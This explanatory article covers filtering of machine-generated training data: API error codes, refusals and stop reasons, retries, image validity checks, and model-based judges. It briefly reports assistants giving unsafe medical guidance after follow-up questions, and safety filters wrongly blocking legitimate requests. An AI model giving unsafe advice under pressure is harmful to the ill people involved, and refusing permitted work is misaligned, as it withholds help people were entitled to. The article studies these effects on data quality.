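# Quality filtering of machine-generated training data: API errors, invalid images and model-based judges

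## What goes wrong in machine-generated training data, and what do filters do about it?

Machine-generated training data, also called synthetic data, consists of examples in which an AI model produced at least one part, such as a question, an answer, a caption, a label or an image. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a textbook chapter, describes the basic method, in which developers send prompts to a strong model, pair each prompt with the reply, and train a smaller model on the pairs. Early datasets held tens of thousands of short examples, while recent ones hold millions of prompts with much longer replies.

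Developers use machine-written material in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, and in pre-training, the much longer phase that comes first. Image generators, for instance, now learn largely from captions that another model wrote.

The model that produces the examples is called the generator. For text about pictures, it is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers usually reach the generator through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A script sends requests to the API and saves whatever comes back. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for this work, includes a script of about ten lines that reads a PDF handbook, has OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write question-answer pairs from it, checks each answer against its source passage and exports a training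 file, without anyone having to read the pairs.

### One record, from request to training file

A developer who wants to teach a model to read scientific charts might write a script that sends each chart to a VLM with an instruction such as "write a multiple-choice question about this figure and mark the right option". The script then splits the reply into question, options and answer, and adds them as one line to the training file. Many things can go wrong along the way, and the later failures are harder to see than the early ones.

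Sometimes an API returns no usable output. The image-generation APIs tested in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) could return error codes for an unavailable service, an exceeded rate limit, an empty account or a request blocked for its content. These codes don't always show why a request failed. One model, Nano Banana, returned only UNKNOWN for prompts that other models had refused because of their content. A refusal can also arrive as ordinary text, such as an apology in the caption field.

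If a model also generates the image, the image may be blank. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) catches blank images with a simple calculation, pixel variance, which measures how much the values differ across an image and falls to nearly zero when the whole image is one colour. An image file can also open and look sharp but still be defective. *Poplar* (2026), a pipeline for making pictures of people, lists defects including cropped faces, wrong anatomy and duplicated layouts.

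Some samples also pair an image with text that does not match it. *Bee* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to "solve the function problem" attached to a photograph of oranges. *VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler case in ArXivQA, a set of more than 100,000 machine-written questions about scientific figures. One figure illustrated an embedding space, a kind of map on which a model places similar items close together. The generator treated the figure as a photograph and asked for its main subject, and the stored answer is an elephant near water and a wall.

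False or unsupported answers are harder to catch because the record looks fine. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, describes a pie chart that shows category names but no percentages. The stored answer to a question about one slice is 20.76%. That figure may well match the data behind the chart, but nobody could read it from the image. A model trained on many such records is rewarded for giving precise figures that the images don't show.

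Finally, an answer can be correct but useless for teaching chart reading. Another ArXivQA question is what "exponential moving average" refers to. The answer, a smoothing technique for trends, is correct, but a student could give it without looking at the chart, so the record provides no practice in reading charts.

Li and colleagues checked 100 ArXivQA records and found 37 bad ones. In 19 the text contradicted the visual evidence, 7 reflected a misunderstanding of the figure's purpose, 6 did not need the figure, and 5 needed knowledge from elsewhere in the paper. With only 100 records, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%, but other audits found similar rates. Human reviewers in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) deleted 40.86% of the machine-generated questions about objects and 44.31% of those about attributes. One deleted question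 asked what accessory the woman eating a hot dog was wearing, but the image showed a market scene where no one was eating.

Rejection rates are much lower for some tasks. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) requested 856 images of damaged insulators from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and a human reviewer rejected only 24 (2.9%). Part of the gap comes from the standard applied, because it is easier for an image to look like a realistic defect than for every part of a question to be true of a picture.

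### Keeping and dropping

A filter keeps some records and removes the rest. Some filters are ordinary code. Others use a judge, a language model or VLM that developers prompt to score, label or compare examples. If a filter produces a score, the developer sets a threshold and keeps records that score at or above it. A longer script in *CuratorKIT* sets a threshold of 0.7 both for how well the source passage supports an answer and for general quality. It also uses a second model as the judge to avoid self-leniency, according to a comment in the script.

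A filter can let a bad record through (a false keep) or discard a good one (a false drop). At ArXivQA's error rate, 1,000 records would include 370 bad ones and 630 good ones. A filter that catches 80% of the bad records and wrongly drops 10% of the good ones would keep 74 bad records and 567 good ones. The share of bad records would fall from 37% to about 12%, but 63 good records would be lost. Raising the threshold would typically reduce false keeps and increase false drops.

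Which error matters more depends on the project. Zhang and colleagues, who built a set of 15 million question-answer pairs, chose to accept false drops. Their judge compares the conclusion of each new solution with the stored answer, and a correct solution can fail because it uses a different unit or a synonym. They could have recovered many of these solutions by generating and checking dozens of candidates per question, but they considered that impractical for tens of millions of records.

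### Why filters run in layers

Some checks cost far more than others. Testing whether a file opens takes very little computer time, while asking a large VLM to compare an answer with an image requires another paid API call. Developers therefore run the cheap filters first, so that fewer records reach the expensive ones. The table shows 100,000 records passing through four layers of filters. All prices and drop rates are illustrative.

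| Layer | Price per record | Records in | Cost | Share dropped | Records out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: reply is present, complete and readable | $0.00001 | 100,000 | $1 | 10% | 90,000 |
| Code: image opens, is not blank, is large enough | $0.0001 | 90,000 | $9 | 10% | 81,000 |
| Text-only judge reads question and answer | $0.001 | 81,000 | $81 | one third | 54,000 |
| VLM judge compares the answer with the image | $0.01 | 54,000 | $540 | 25% | 40,500 |

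The total comes to $631. Running the same four layers in reverse would leave the same 40,500 records but cost about $1,080, because the VLM judge would process all 100,000. Human review of 100,000 images would take one person about 278 hours at the insulator project's rate of roughly ten seconds per image.

In the same project, 856 image requests cost $116.49, or almost 14 cents each. That is more than ten times the price of the most expensive check in the table, so wrongly discarding an image wastes far more money than checking it.

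Running the lowest-cost filter first is only a rule of thumb, though. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) derived the exact rule in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*. Suppose each filter costs *c* per record and passes a share *p* of records. Running filter A before filter B costs an average of *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> per record, since B only processes the records that A passes. The reverse order costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. A should therefore go first whenever *c*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) is smaller than *c*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>). In a longer sequence, swapping two adjacent filters that break this rule never raises the average cost, so repeated swaps lead to the best order overall.

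The ratio is the cost of one rejection. Suppose one check costs $0.001 per record and drops 1% of records, while another costs $0.002 and drops 40%. Each rejection then costs 10 cents with the first check and half a cent with the second. On 100,000 records, running both checks costs $298 if the cheaper one goes first and $260 if the more expensive one does. In the table above, the cost per rejection rises from layer to layer, so that order happens to be the best one.

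The proof assumes that the filters fail records independently of one another, but real filters often do not. A blank image would fail both the variance test and the VLM judge, so the judge rejects a smaller share once the variance test has run. A developer therefore has to measure the filters on real data. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025), a data-processing system, does some of this measuring. It estimates each filter's speed on the data before the full run, then reorders the filters accordingly. An earlier version put slow operations last, which its developers found was not always right.

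Some of the ordering has nothing to do with money. No judge can compare a caption with an image that will not open.

Early filtering layers can greatly reduce the number of examples a model has to judge. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) describes a collection of before-and-after screenshots from software interfaces. Removing repeated page templates left 8.2 million pairs, and using image comparison to remove pairs with no visible change nearly halved that to 4.3 million. A VLM then checked the remaining pairs for system errors and rendering faults, which left 3.4 million.

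Li and colleagues filtered much more strictly, keeping under 8% of the 261,116 question-answer pairs they generated from paragraphs in which scientists discuss their own figures. Text-only checks cut the set to 55,372 pairs. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered each remaining question three times with the figure in view, and the team kept a pair only if at least two answers matched the stored one. This left 20,272 pairs. Each kept pair took about 59 calls to the text model DeepSeek-V3, 13 to GPT-4o and 9 to o4-mini. When people examined a sample of the rejected pairs, they found that most, but not all, were erroneous.

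### Two pipelines

Large projects only partly order their stages by this cost logic. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes seven stages for a model that generates images from text. The team excludes images made by other AI models, citing artefacts and distorted lettering, but a Qwen vision-language model wrote many of the captions.

Stage 1 removes broken files, low-resolution images, duplicates and offensive material. Stage 2 removes images that are rotated, blurred, too bright or dark, oversaturated, nearly uniform or noisy. Stage 3 is the first to check captions. It uses similarity scores to remove web captions that do not fit their images, and another filter discards entries such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image." Stage 4 focuses on images containing text. It sorts them by language, drops those with very dense or tiny text, and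 adds specially rendered text. Stage 5 raises the resolution and screens for poor composition, watermarks and QR codes. Stage 6 rebalances the categories and adds portraits, and stage 7 adds even larger images and keeps only the best of each category.

These stages run alongside training. The model first learns from a huge, loosely filtered collection of small images, and the filtering becomes stricter as the model improves. Some filters are applied late partly because they aren't useful earlier. For example, fine lettering hardly matters at 256 pixels.

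*LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters images before captioning them. An image must have more than about a million pixels and a file size of at least 0.15 bytes per pixel, then score at least 60 on an aesthetics model and at least 4.0 on an image-quality model. Similar filters in *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) reduced more than 200 million web images to 140 million. Two VLMs then caption only the images that pass. Next, structural checks remove failed, refused and endlessly repeating captions. Finally, a judge rejects captions that mention things the image does not show. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is also one of the two captioners, so it judges some of its own captions.

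The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for fine-tuning data used to train a model to answer questions. Rules first remove repetitive, incomplete or badly formatted answers. Models then score the rest for correctness and helpfulness, and catch problems that rules tend to miss, such as a sudden switch of language.

### Accurate filters and better models

A filter can be judged by how often it makes the right decision about a record and by whether a model trained on the surviving records turns out better than one trained without the filter. Accurate filtering does not guarantee a better model.

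Filtering did help in Li and colleagues' case. They fine-tuned the same VLM on equally large samples from different points in their pipeline. Unfiltered pairs lowered its average score on outside tests by 0.37 percentage points, and fully filtered pairs raised it by 2.05.

MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a case in which extra filtering lowered a model's scores. The team started with 1.18 billion web images, most of them paired with machine-written captions during training. An extra filter for size, proportions, brightness, saturation, visual detail, watermarks and naturalness kept 43.35% of them. The team then trained two small image generators of identical design for 1.6 million steps each, one with the extra filter and one without. The filtered model scored slightly lower on GenEval, a standard test of image generation (0.624 against 0.648), and much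 lower on drawing legible text (0.118 against 0.524).

This comparison used a single early run on each dataset, so the smaller difference may mean little, but the collapse in text is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that much legible text appears in posters, slides and screenshots, which often fail these checks because of their plain backgrounds and unusual proportions. The team left the filter out of its final recipe and now keeps images with watermarks or blurred faces, mentioning the flaw in the captions.

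## How are failed API calls, refusals and cut-off answers found and removed?

The filtering step that takes the least compute removes replies that contain no usable answer. It needs no judge model, because an API reply normally includes fields that show whether the request worked and why the text ended. But each provider arranges these fields differently, and some refusals don't show up in any of them.

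### Why a success code is not enough

Every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means the server handled the request. Codes in the 400s generally mean something was wrong with the request. For example, 429 usually means a client has sent requests too fast. Codes in the 500s generally mean the server failed. Anthropic's Claude API uses 500 for an unexpected internal error, 504 for a request that timed out and 529 for an overloaded service.

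Errors from failed API calls seldom reach the training file. The API returns error details instead of an answer, and Anthropic's Python library stops the script unless the developer has written code to handle the error.

Refusals are easier to miss. Anthropic returns them with code 200 and warns that monitoring based only on error rates will not show them. In one of its examples, the response contains an empty list in place of the answer and a note that the request fell into the policy category "cyber". A script that checked only for code 200 would save the question with a blank answer.

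A test for blank answers would catch that record, but not every refusal. Many programs stream replies, receiving the text piece by piece as the model writes it. If a safety classifier stops the reply halfway, the program already has the beginning. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* shows a reply whose text is "Hello.." and whose stop reason is a refusal. Anthropic also notes that a server error can occur mid-stream, after the server has sent code 200. In either case, the script is left with a fragment that could be mistaken for a short answer.

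### Why the text ended

The more useful field records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* calls it `stop_reason`, while OpenAI's *Chat* reference and Google's *Safety and content filters* call it a finish reason. The table lists the main values for text. Length limits are measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
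|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `end_turn` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The model wrote a stop sequence that the developer had set | `stop_sequence` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The reply reached the token limit | `max_tokens` | `length` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| A safety filter intervened | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or `SPII` (sensitive personal data) |

OpenAI also has a separate `refusal` field, which holds the model's explanation when the model itself declines a request. A script that reads only the usual content field will miss it. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, a cut-off reply has the status `incomplete`, and a refusal is a content item with its own type.

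If a Google filter blocks the question, the reply contains a block reason and no answer. If a filter blocks the answer, it erases the text, and Google's sample Python code then prints `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. A script that doesn't check for this could save the word "None" as a caption.

The hardest case comes from image generation. Google explains that a model may itself decline an unsafe prompt, usually with a sentence saying that it can't generate unsafe images. The finish reason is then `STOP`, the same value that marks a normal ending. The reply contains text and ended normally, and only the missing image gives it away. (Safety filters may also return a blank image, which is a matter for the image checks.)

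### The checks in order

A script can run the checks in order from the simplest to the most error-prone. It first checks the status code and sends any unsuccessful call to a retry queue. For streamed replies, it also has to look for error messages in the stream.

The next step is to check the stop reason, which records why the model stopped generating text. Listing the values to keep is safer than listing the values to drop, because providers add new ones. For example, Anthropic now has a value for replies that fill the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can handle at once), though older Claude models return it only if the developer opts in. A script that rejected only `max_tokens` and `refusal` would keep those cut-off replies.

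Sample code written for chat applications can cause problems when it is used to generate training data. One of Anthropic's samples adds the notice "[Response truncated due to max_tokens limit]" to cut-off answers. The notice helps a person reading the answer, but a model trained on such records could learn to write it. Another sample asks the model to continue and joins the pieces, which may leave a noticeable break between them. For training data, the simplest remedy is to rerun the request with a higher token limit.

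The third check is for empty output, which can occur even with a normal stop reason. Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens without writing anything, typically after receiving the result of a tool such as a calculator. Sending the empty reply back doesn't help, according to Anthropic. The usual cause is extra text after the tool result, so the developer can remove that text or, if that doesn't work, add a new message asking the model to continue.

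The script then checks each answer's structure. Pipelines often ask for answers in JSON, a text format with named fields, and define the required fields in a schema. OpenAI's JSON mode produces valid JSON but may leave out fields. Its Structured Outputs feature also follows the schema. Both can fail if the model refuses or runs out of tokens.

A record can also fit the schema and still be false. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the fields even when the input has nothing to do with them, and may invent values. For example, a schema check would accept OpenAI's sample record of a research paper on interstellar navigation whether or not the paper existed. Developers can reduce the problem by telling the model to return empty fields when the input doesn't suit the task.

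Length limits catch some of what remains. The *Qwen-Image* pipeline, for instance, removes excessively long captions. For *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) removed conversations with few tokens per message from a chat-app dataset and found that these were mostly nonsense or plain numbers. The same rule would remove good examples from a set of arithmetic problems, where "7" may be a complete answer, so developers have to set the limits separately for each task.

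Repetition needs its own check because the stop reason catches only some cases. If a developer turns on JSON mode without asking for JSON in the prompt, OpenAI's models may write blank space until they reach the token limit, and the stop reason will show this. But a model can also repeat itself for a while and then stop normally. One simple test measures the share of a text's five-word sequences that are distinct. If a 300-word caption repeats "a red car on the street" 50 times, it has 296 five-word sequences but only 6 distinct ones, or 2%. In an ordinary caption, nearly all of them would be distinct. Song lyrics and tables often repeat themselves legitimately, so this test also removes some good text.

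### Refusal phrases

The last check searches the text for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" or "as an AI language model". It is needed because refusals like Google's image apology end with a normal finish reason. It also works on datasets generated by others, where the API fields are usually missing. The search takes almost no computing time, and anyone can read the list of phrases to see why a record failed.

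Searching for fixed phrases can remove good data because it ignores what the words mean. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a filter that discards apologies saved as captions. If a developer built a similar filter by searching for "Sorry, I cannot", it would also discard an accurate caption of a cartoon in which a robot holds a sign reading "Sorry, I cannot dance". Such captions are plausible because the Qwen team, in its example instructions, tells the captioning model to copy any visible text into the caption, in quotation marks.

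Suppose 500 of 100,000 captions are refusals, and a phrase list finds 90% of them but also matches 0.2% of the good captions. It would discard 450 refusals and 199 good captions, so almost a third of the discarded captions would be good. Few good captions would be lost overall, but almost all of them would describe images that contain writing.

A phrase list also misses refusals in unexpected wording or in other languages, and it handles partial refusals badly. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) note in *TAF-MED*, a test of whether models give unsafe medical advice, that refusal language can appear alongside partial information about the case. Deleting every such answer would remove real content, but keeping them all would leave many partial refusals in the data.

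A developer can reduce false matches by searching only the opening of a reply and ignoring text in quotation marks. They can also send the matches to a judge instead of deleting them. In the example above, the judge would have to read only 649 captions.

### Retry, change model or drop

The right response to a failed check depends on the cause. Overloads and lost connections are often temporary, so a script can wait and resend the request. Anthropic's software library retries twice by default, waiting longer each time. If each attempt failed independently 5% of the time, one request in 8,000 would fail all three attempts. During an outage, failures are not independent, and the script needs to wait much longer. A sudden jump in traffic can also trigger 429 errors, so Anthropic recommends increasing traffic gradually.

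Some errors persist until a person fixes the cause. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), the API rejected whole batches of requests because the account balance was too low, and retrying would not have worked until someone paid.

Failed calls can make up a large part of a dataset. For *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to maths problems from four models and had a fifth model mark where each solution first went wrong. They then removed 1,367 records with API errors (22.4%) and 52 with invalid JSON (0.9%), which left 4,680. The paper gives the raw total as 6,000, but these counts add up to 6,099, which fits the percentages better. A later check for contradictory labels removed another 1,019 records, fewer than were lost to API errors.

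The paper gives no cause for the API errors and mentions no retries. If the script had tried each request three times and the attempts were independent, about 61% of attempts would have had to fail to lose 22.4% of the records. That would be a very high rate for temporary faults. More likely, the team either did not retry or faced a lasting problem, such as solutions too long for the API to process. A length problem would matter more, because the study is about models that get stuck in long reasoning, and the lost records would include many of the longest solutions.

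Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to a different model, because retrying with the same model usually produces another refusal. If the refusal is in the category `reasoning_extraction`, the developer should change the prompt instead.

A rejected request can succeed when sent again. Shao and colleagues sent 14,400 requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, most of them harmless probability puzzles about combining several reports. OpenAI's system rejected four before the model answered, with code 400 and a message that the prompt might violate its usage policy. When the team resent them, all four returned valid answers.

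The team then changed its rule and recorded nine later rejections as refusals without retrying them. Some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a retry, although four successes in four retries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The loss hardly mattered here, since 14,389 of the 14,400 requests ended with a valid answer. Still, a request that returns a status code in the 400s can succeed when retried, and one extra attempt costs very little.

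Repeated attempts can change what a dataset represents. Jamil and Schmitt retried only after technical failures, never because of what an answer contained, and kept answers that had hit the length limit. They were measuring how models behave, and replacing unwelcome answers would have distorted the result. A developer building training data can pick the best of several answers, but should record the number of attempts, since a question that needed five attempts probably differs from one that needed one.

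A sensible routine would be to retry server errors with increasing waits, resend a rejected prompt once, then try a second model, and drop the record only if that also fails. If the second model answers most of the questions on one topic, though, the trained model may learn a different style for that topic, along with the second model's mistakes.

### Dropped records are not a random sample

Removing a refusal is usually right for the individual record, but refusals cluster in certain subjects, so removing them shifts the balance of the dataset. Suppose a developer sends 5,000 requests about cooking and 5,000 about infectious diseases, and the generator refuses 2% of the cooking requests and 40% of the disease requests. That leaves 4,900 cooking records and 3,000 disease records, so the share about disease falls from 50% of the requests to 38% of the data.

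To get 4,900 disease records, the developer would need to send about 8,170 requests instead of 5,000. Even then, the mix within the topic could be wrong. Suppose half of the disease questions are basic and half are advanced, with refusal rates of 10% and 70%. The overall refusal rate is still 40%, but advanced questions fall from half of the topic to a quarter. Sending more requests in the same proportions doesn't change that share. The developer has to count refusals by subtopic, or at least by difficulty, and send extra requests for each group separately.

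Blocked answers could leave a dataset short of quotations, less common languages, pictures of people, and parts of biology and chemistry. Google can stop a text answer that may recite existing material, and its catch-all code `OTHER` can cover languages that the API does not support. Its image filters have categories for celebrities, children and faces. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can occasionally block legitimate requests.

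Technical failures can cause a similar skew. If a script works through its topics one at a time and the API fails for an hour, all the missing examples may come from one topic. Shao and colleagues sent requests in random order so that any fault would be spread across all the conditions in their experiment. They also set each batch to stop if more than 5% of its requests failed.

### When refusals belong in the data

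A refusal is never a useful image caption. Deciding which refusals to remove is harder when the data will train a general assistant, because developers want it to decline some requests and to admit when it can't answer.

*The Poison of Alignment*, by Bekbayev and colleagues, made an early argument for removing refusals. They combined conversations from their chat app with a public dataset, then removed what they called aligned answers, in which the assistant was reluctant to give the information requested. This removed about a third of the data. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the data with and without those answers.

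| Test | Original Llama 2 | Aligned answers kept | Aligned answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Removing the answers improved all four scores, by 4% to 33% in relative terms. The largest relative gain, on HumanEval, amounts to only five more problems solved out of 164 (20 instead of 15). On HumanEval and DROP, both fine-tuned models did worse than the original model. The filtered dataset was also a third smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of refusals from other effects of removing that much data. The team tested only knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

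Newer evidence from medicine shows why some refusals are worth teaching. Jamil and Schmitt gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 500 conversations in which a seriously ill person planned to treat themselves and asked about medication. Of the resulting 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe answer. When the first answer was safe, the model still gave unsafe guidance later in 61.4% of cases, often after a follow-up question that sounded educational or hypothetical. They did not train any models, so they did not test a remedy, but a dataset without any refusals would contain no examples of an assistant holding its position.

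The refusals in an API log are poor examples for teaching a model to decline requests, because many have no text and others are false alarms, like the rejected probability puzzles. A developer would do better to choose the requests the model should decline and write or generate a full reply to each, explaining the problem and offering whatever safe help is possible. Those records need a label that exempts them from the phrase list, which would otherwise delete them.

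## How does a pipeline decide whether an image is usable?

When a record includes an image, the pipeline has to check the image as well as the reply. Suppose a developer wants a VLM to caption street scenes. Some images never download, and others open but are completely black. A few are sharp close-ups of a wall, which nobody could caption usefully. Code can detect a missing file with near certainty, but deciding whether a picture suits the project takes judgement.

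| Level | Question | Typical failures | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Does the image arrive, open and have a workable size and shape? | Dead link, half-saved file, thumbnail, very long strip | Ordinary code |
| Content | Does it show anything real? | Black or blank frame, heavy blur, "image not available" notice | Pixel statistics, counts of identical files |
| Purpose | Can the project use what it shows? | Unrecognisable subject, broken geometry, unintended text, watermark | Embedding classifier or VLM |

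### Fetching and opening the file

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, partly for copyright reasons, and links stop working over time. In June 2024, Wang, Lin and colleagues could download only 99.6 million of the 128 million captioned web images in DataComp-Medium, a loss of 22% (*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, 2025). They could download only half of OBELICS, or 70.5 million of its 141 million web documents that mix text and pictures.

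OBELICS did worse partly because the team discarded a whole document if any of its images was invalid. If 22% of links are dead and they fail independently, a document with three images has about a 47% chance of being kept. Removing just the dead image would keep the text, but could leave sentences that refer to a missing picture.

Pipelines sometimes lose more images to other causes than to dead links. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Park and colleagues (2026) downloaded web images for a VLM to recaption. The table shows their progress in April 2026 through the largest source, a much bigger DataComp collection.

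| Outcome | Images | Share of links tried |
|---|---|---|
| Links tried | 371.8 million | 100% |
| Downloaded | 282.9 million | 76.1% |
| Downloaded but too small | 129.8 million | 34.9% |
| Usable | 147.0 million | 39.6% |

The most common download errors were code 403, which means the server refused access (6.5% of links), code 404, which means the file was not found (6.4%), and web domains that no longer existed (2.9%). The size limit, which required the shorter side to be at least 256 pixels, removed more images than all the download failures combined and accounted for about 96% of the losses after download.

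*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) applied the same minimum to the longer side, so a photo of 400 by 200 pixels would pass its test but fail the one for the shorter side. Its limits on extreme sizes and shapes removed only about 0.01% of the initial 110.6 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia. Photo archives probably contain far fewer icons and thumbnails than ordinary web pages.

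The right size limit depends on the task. A cat is still recognisable at 200 pixels across, but the labels on a chart may not be readable. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also released the image files themselves instead of links, so later users won't lose a fifth of the data.

Generated images don't depend on web links that can break, but their files can still be damaged when saved. *Poplar*, the pipeline for pictures of people, reopens each saved file to catch truncated ones. Unlike a web crawler that finds a photo missing, it can replace a failed image. It runs the generator again with the same prompt and a new random seed, and logs every attempt.

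### Blank frames and placeholders

Simple pixel statistics catch most empty images. *BlendFusion* (Venkatesh and Velury, 2026) gives a full set of thresholds. Its pipeline renders pictures from 3D scenes, such as a barbershop and a city square, by placing a virtual camera at eight points around each object. Some views are useless because a wall hides the object or the light doesn't reach it.

The pipeline drops an image if the target object covers no pixels. It also drops an image if its average brightness is below 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, its pixel variance is below 300, or more than 30% of its pixels are almost black (5 or less).

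These rules can discard good images and keep useless ones. A white slide with a short black title covering 0.4% of its area has a variance of 255² × 0.004 × 0.996, or about 259, so the variance rule would discard it as blank. An empty frame covered in random noise with a standard deviation of 20 has a variance of 400 and would pass. The rule about black pixels would remove many good night photographs. Developers therefore have to set such thresholds using samples of their own images.

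*Poplar* adds tests for blur and missing colour. The blur test measures how sharply brightness changes across the image, since a blurred image has few hard edges. The colour test suits everyday colour photographs but would reject an entire archive of black-and-white ones. The paper does not report how many images failed these tests.

A black frame can also be a refusal, because some safety filters return a blank image instead of an error. This can differ between generators and between versions of the same one. A developer can check by sending a few prompts that the filter should block and looking at the saved files. If the filter returns blank images, the pipeline should count them by topic, as with refused text.

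Placeholders are harder to detect from pixels. When a photo has been deleted, a website may return an image with the text "image not available". The file opens normally and may be large enough. If black letters cover 5% of a white background, the pixel variance is about 3,090, ten times the threshold.

A pipeline can detect placeholder images by their repetition, because the same file arrives from many different addresses. It can compute a hash of each file, a short code derived from the file's contents, and count how often each hash occurs. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used hashes to confirm that no exact copies remained in their dataset. Ordinary duplicate removal would still leave one copy of each placeholder, so the most repeated files are worth inspecting before the extras are deleted.

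Both kinds of test usually miss watermarked photos, because each photo is a different file with plenty of detail. Finding them takes a trained detector or a VLM. The Qwen-Image and MOSS-Image teams made different choices about whether to drop them.

### Comparing the image with short descriptions

A picture can pass all the earlier tests and still be the wrong kind of picture. An embedding model such as CLIP can check for this with fairly little compute. It converts images and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and gives similar lists to a picture and a text that match.

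To build a classifier, a developer writes one short description of a valid image and several of invalid ones. The program measures how similar the image is to each description and applies a softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. Suppose the scaled similarities are 24 for "an image", 21 for "an image with a lot of text" and 20 for "an image of a graph". The share for "valid" is then

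e<sup>24</sup> / (e<sup>24</sup> + e<sup>21</sup> + e<sup>20</sup>) = 1 / (1 + 0.050 + 0.018) ≈ 0.94.

CLIP's raw similarities are small numbers, here 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20, which the model multiplies by about 100. Without this scaling, the same image would get only 0.34, barely more than the one third it would get if all three descriptions fitted equally well.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multimodal Foundation Models using Public Internet Data*, with these descriptions and others. They needed example photos for medical categories, and a web search for a skin disease can return diagrams and pages of text as well as photos. They chose the descriptions by trial and error.

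They multiplied the validity score by two others, which measured how well the surrounding web page fitted the category and how well the image fitted a simplified version of it. The product determined how likely the program was to keep the image, with no threshold applied.

The paper does not report how often the validity score was right. It tests the complete method, which produces a list of possible diagnoses that should contain the correct one a chosen share of the time. With a 90% target on a set of skin photographs, the lists contained the correct diagnosis 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.4% without the three scores. It is unknown how much the validity score contributed to that gain.

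The formula has some weaknesses. Because the shares always add up to 1, an image that fits none of the descriptions is still classified as valid or invalid. A badly blurred photo might score as valid because no description mentions blur. Adding descriptions also changes old results. If the developer in the example added "an image with a watermark" and the picture scored 23 on it, its validity would fall from 0.94 to 0.70, which could put it below the threshold.

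The descriptions also have to suit the project. Rejecting images that match "an image of a graph" makes sense for a dataset of skin photographs, but it would remove nearly everything from a dataset of scientific charts.

### Asking a VLM to inspect the image

A VLM can apply more detailed criteria and give a reason for each decision. Venkatesh and Velury publish the full prompt they use with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model is told to reply in one line with GOOD or BAD and a short factual reason. An image passes if it shows either a recognisable object with enough context to name it or a recognisable scene, such as a forest or a street.

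The prompt also lists reasons to reject an image:

- The view is so close that the subject can't be named with confidence, or more than 30% of the subject is cut off.
- No short noun phrase would identify the object or the scene.
- The rendering is faulty, with objects passing through each other, missing surfaces or bright speckles.
- The picture is too dark, bright, blurred or noisy to make out the main shapes.

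The model must not reject an image for low resolution alone, since every image is only 256 pixels square. It must also reject any image whose best possible caption would be vague. The same model then writes the captions, so if it confidently misidentifies an object, the image can pass the check and enter the dataset with the wrong name in its caption.

In *Poplar*, Qwen3.5-27B evaluates each image once, given together with the prompt that produced it. The model checks for seven kinds of defect, including an obviously artificial look, implausible content and nudity. It then compares the image with the prompt on points such as the number of people, their clothing and the setting, and rates each mismatch as minor, major or critical. One defect or one major mismatch is enough to reject the image. The paper lists these criteria but not the exact wording of the model's instructions.

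That rule makes the inspector strict, but false alarms add up. If each of the seven defect checks independently flagged 2% of good images, the inspector would reject about 13% of good images.

Rejection rates differ enormously between projects:

| Project | Inspector | Images inspected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasegaran and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | About 110 million online photos and other images | 0.3% |
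| *Poplar* | Qwen3.5-27B | 11,765 generated pictures of people | 20.1% |
| Venkatesh and Velury | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17,332 renders that had passed the pixel checks | 35.2% |

Much of the difference must come from the images. People choose what to photograph and upload, while an automatic camera may point at the underside of a chair. The instructions differ too. Chandrasegaran and colleagues mainly looked for nearly blank, blurred or badly exposed pictures. A separate safety filter removed another 0.35%.

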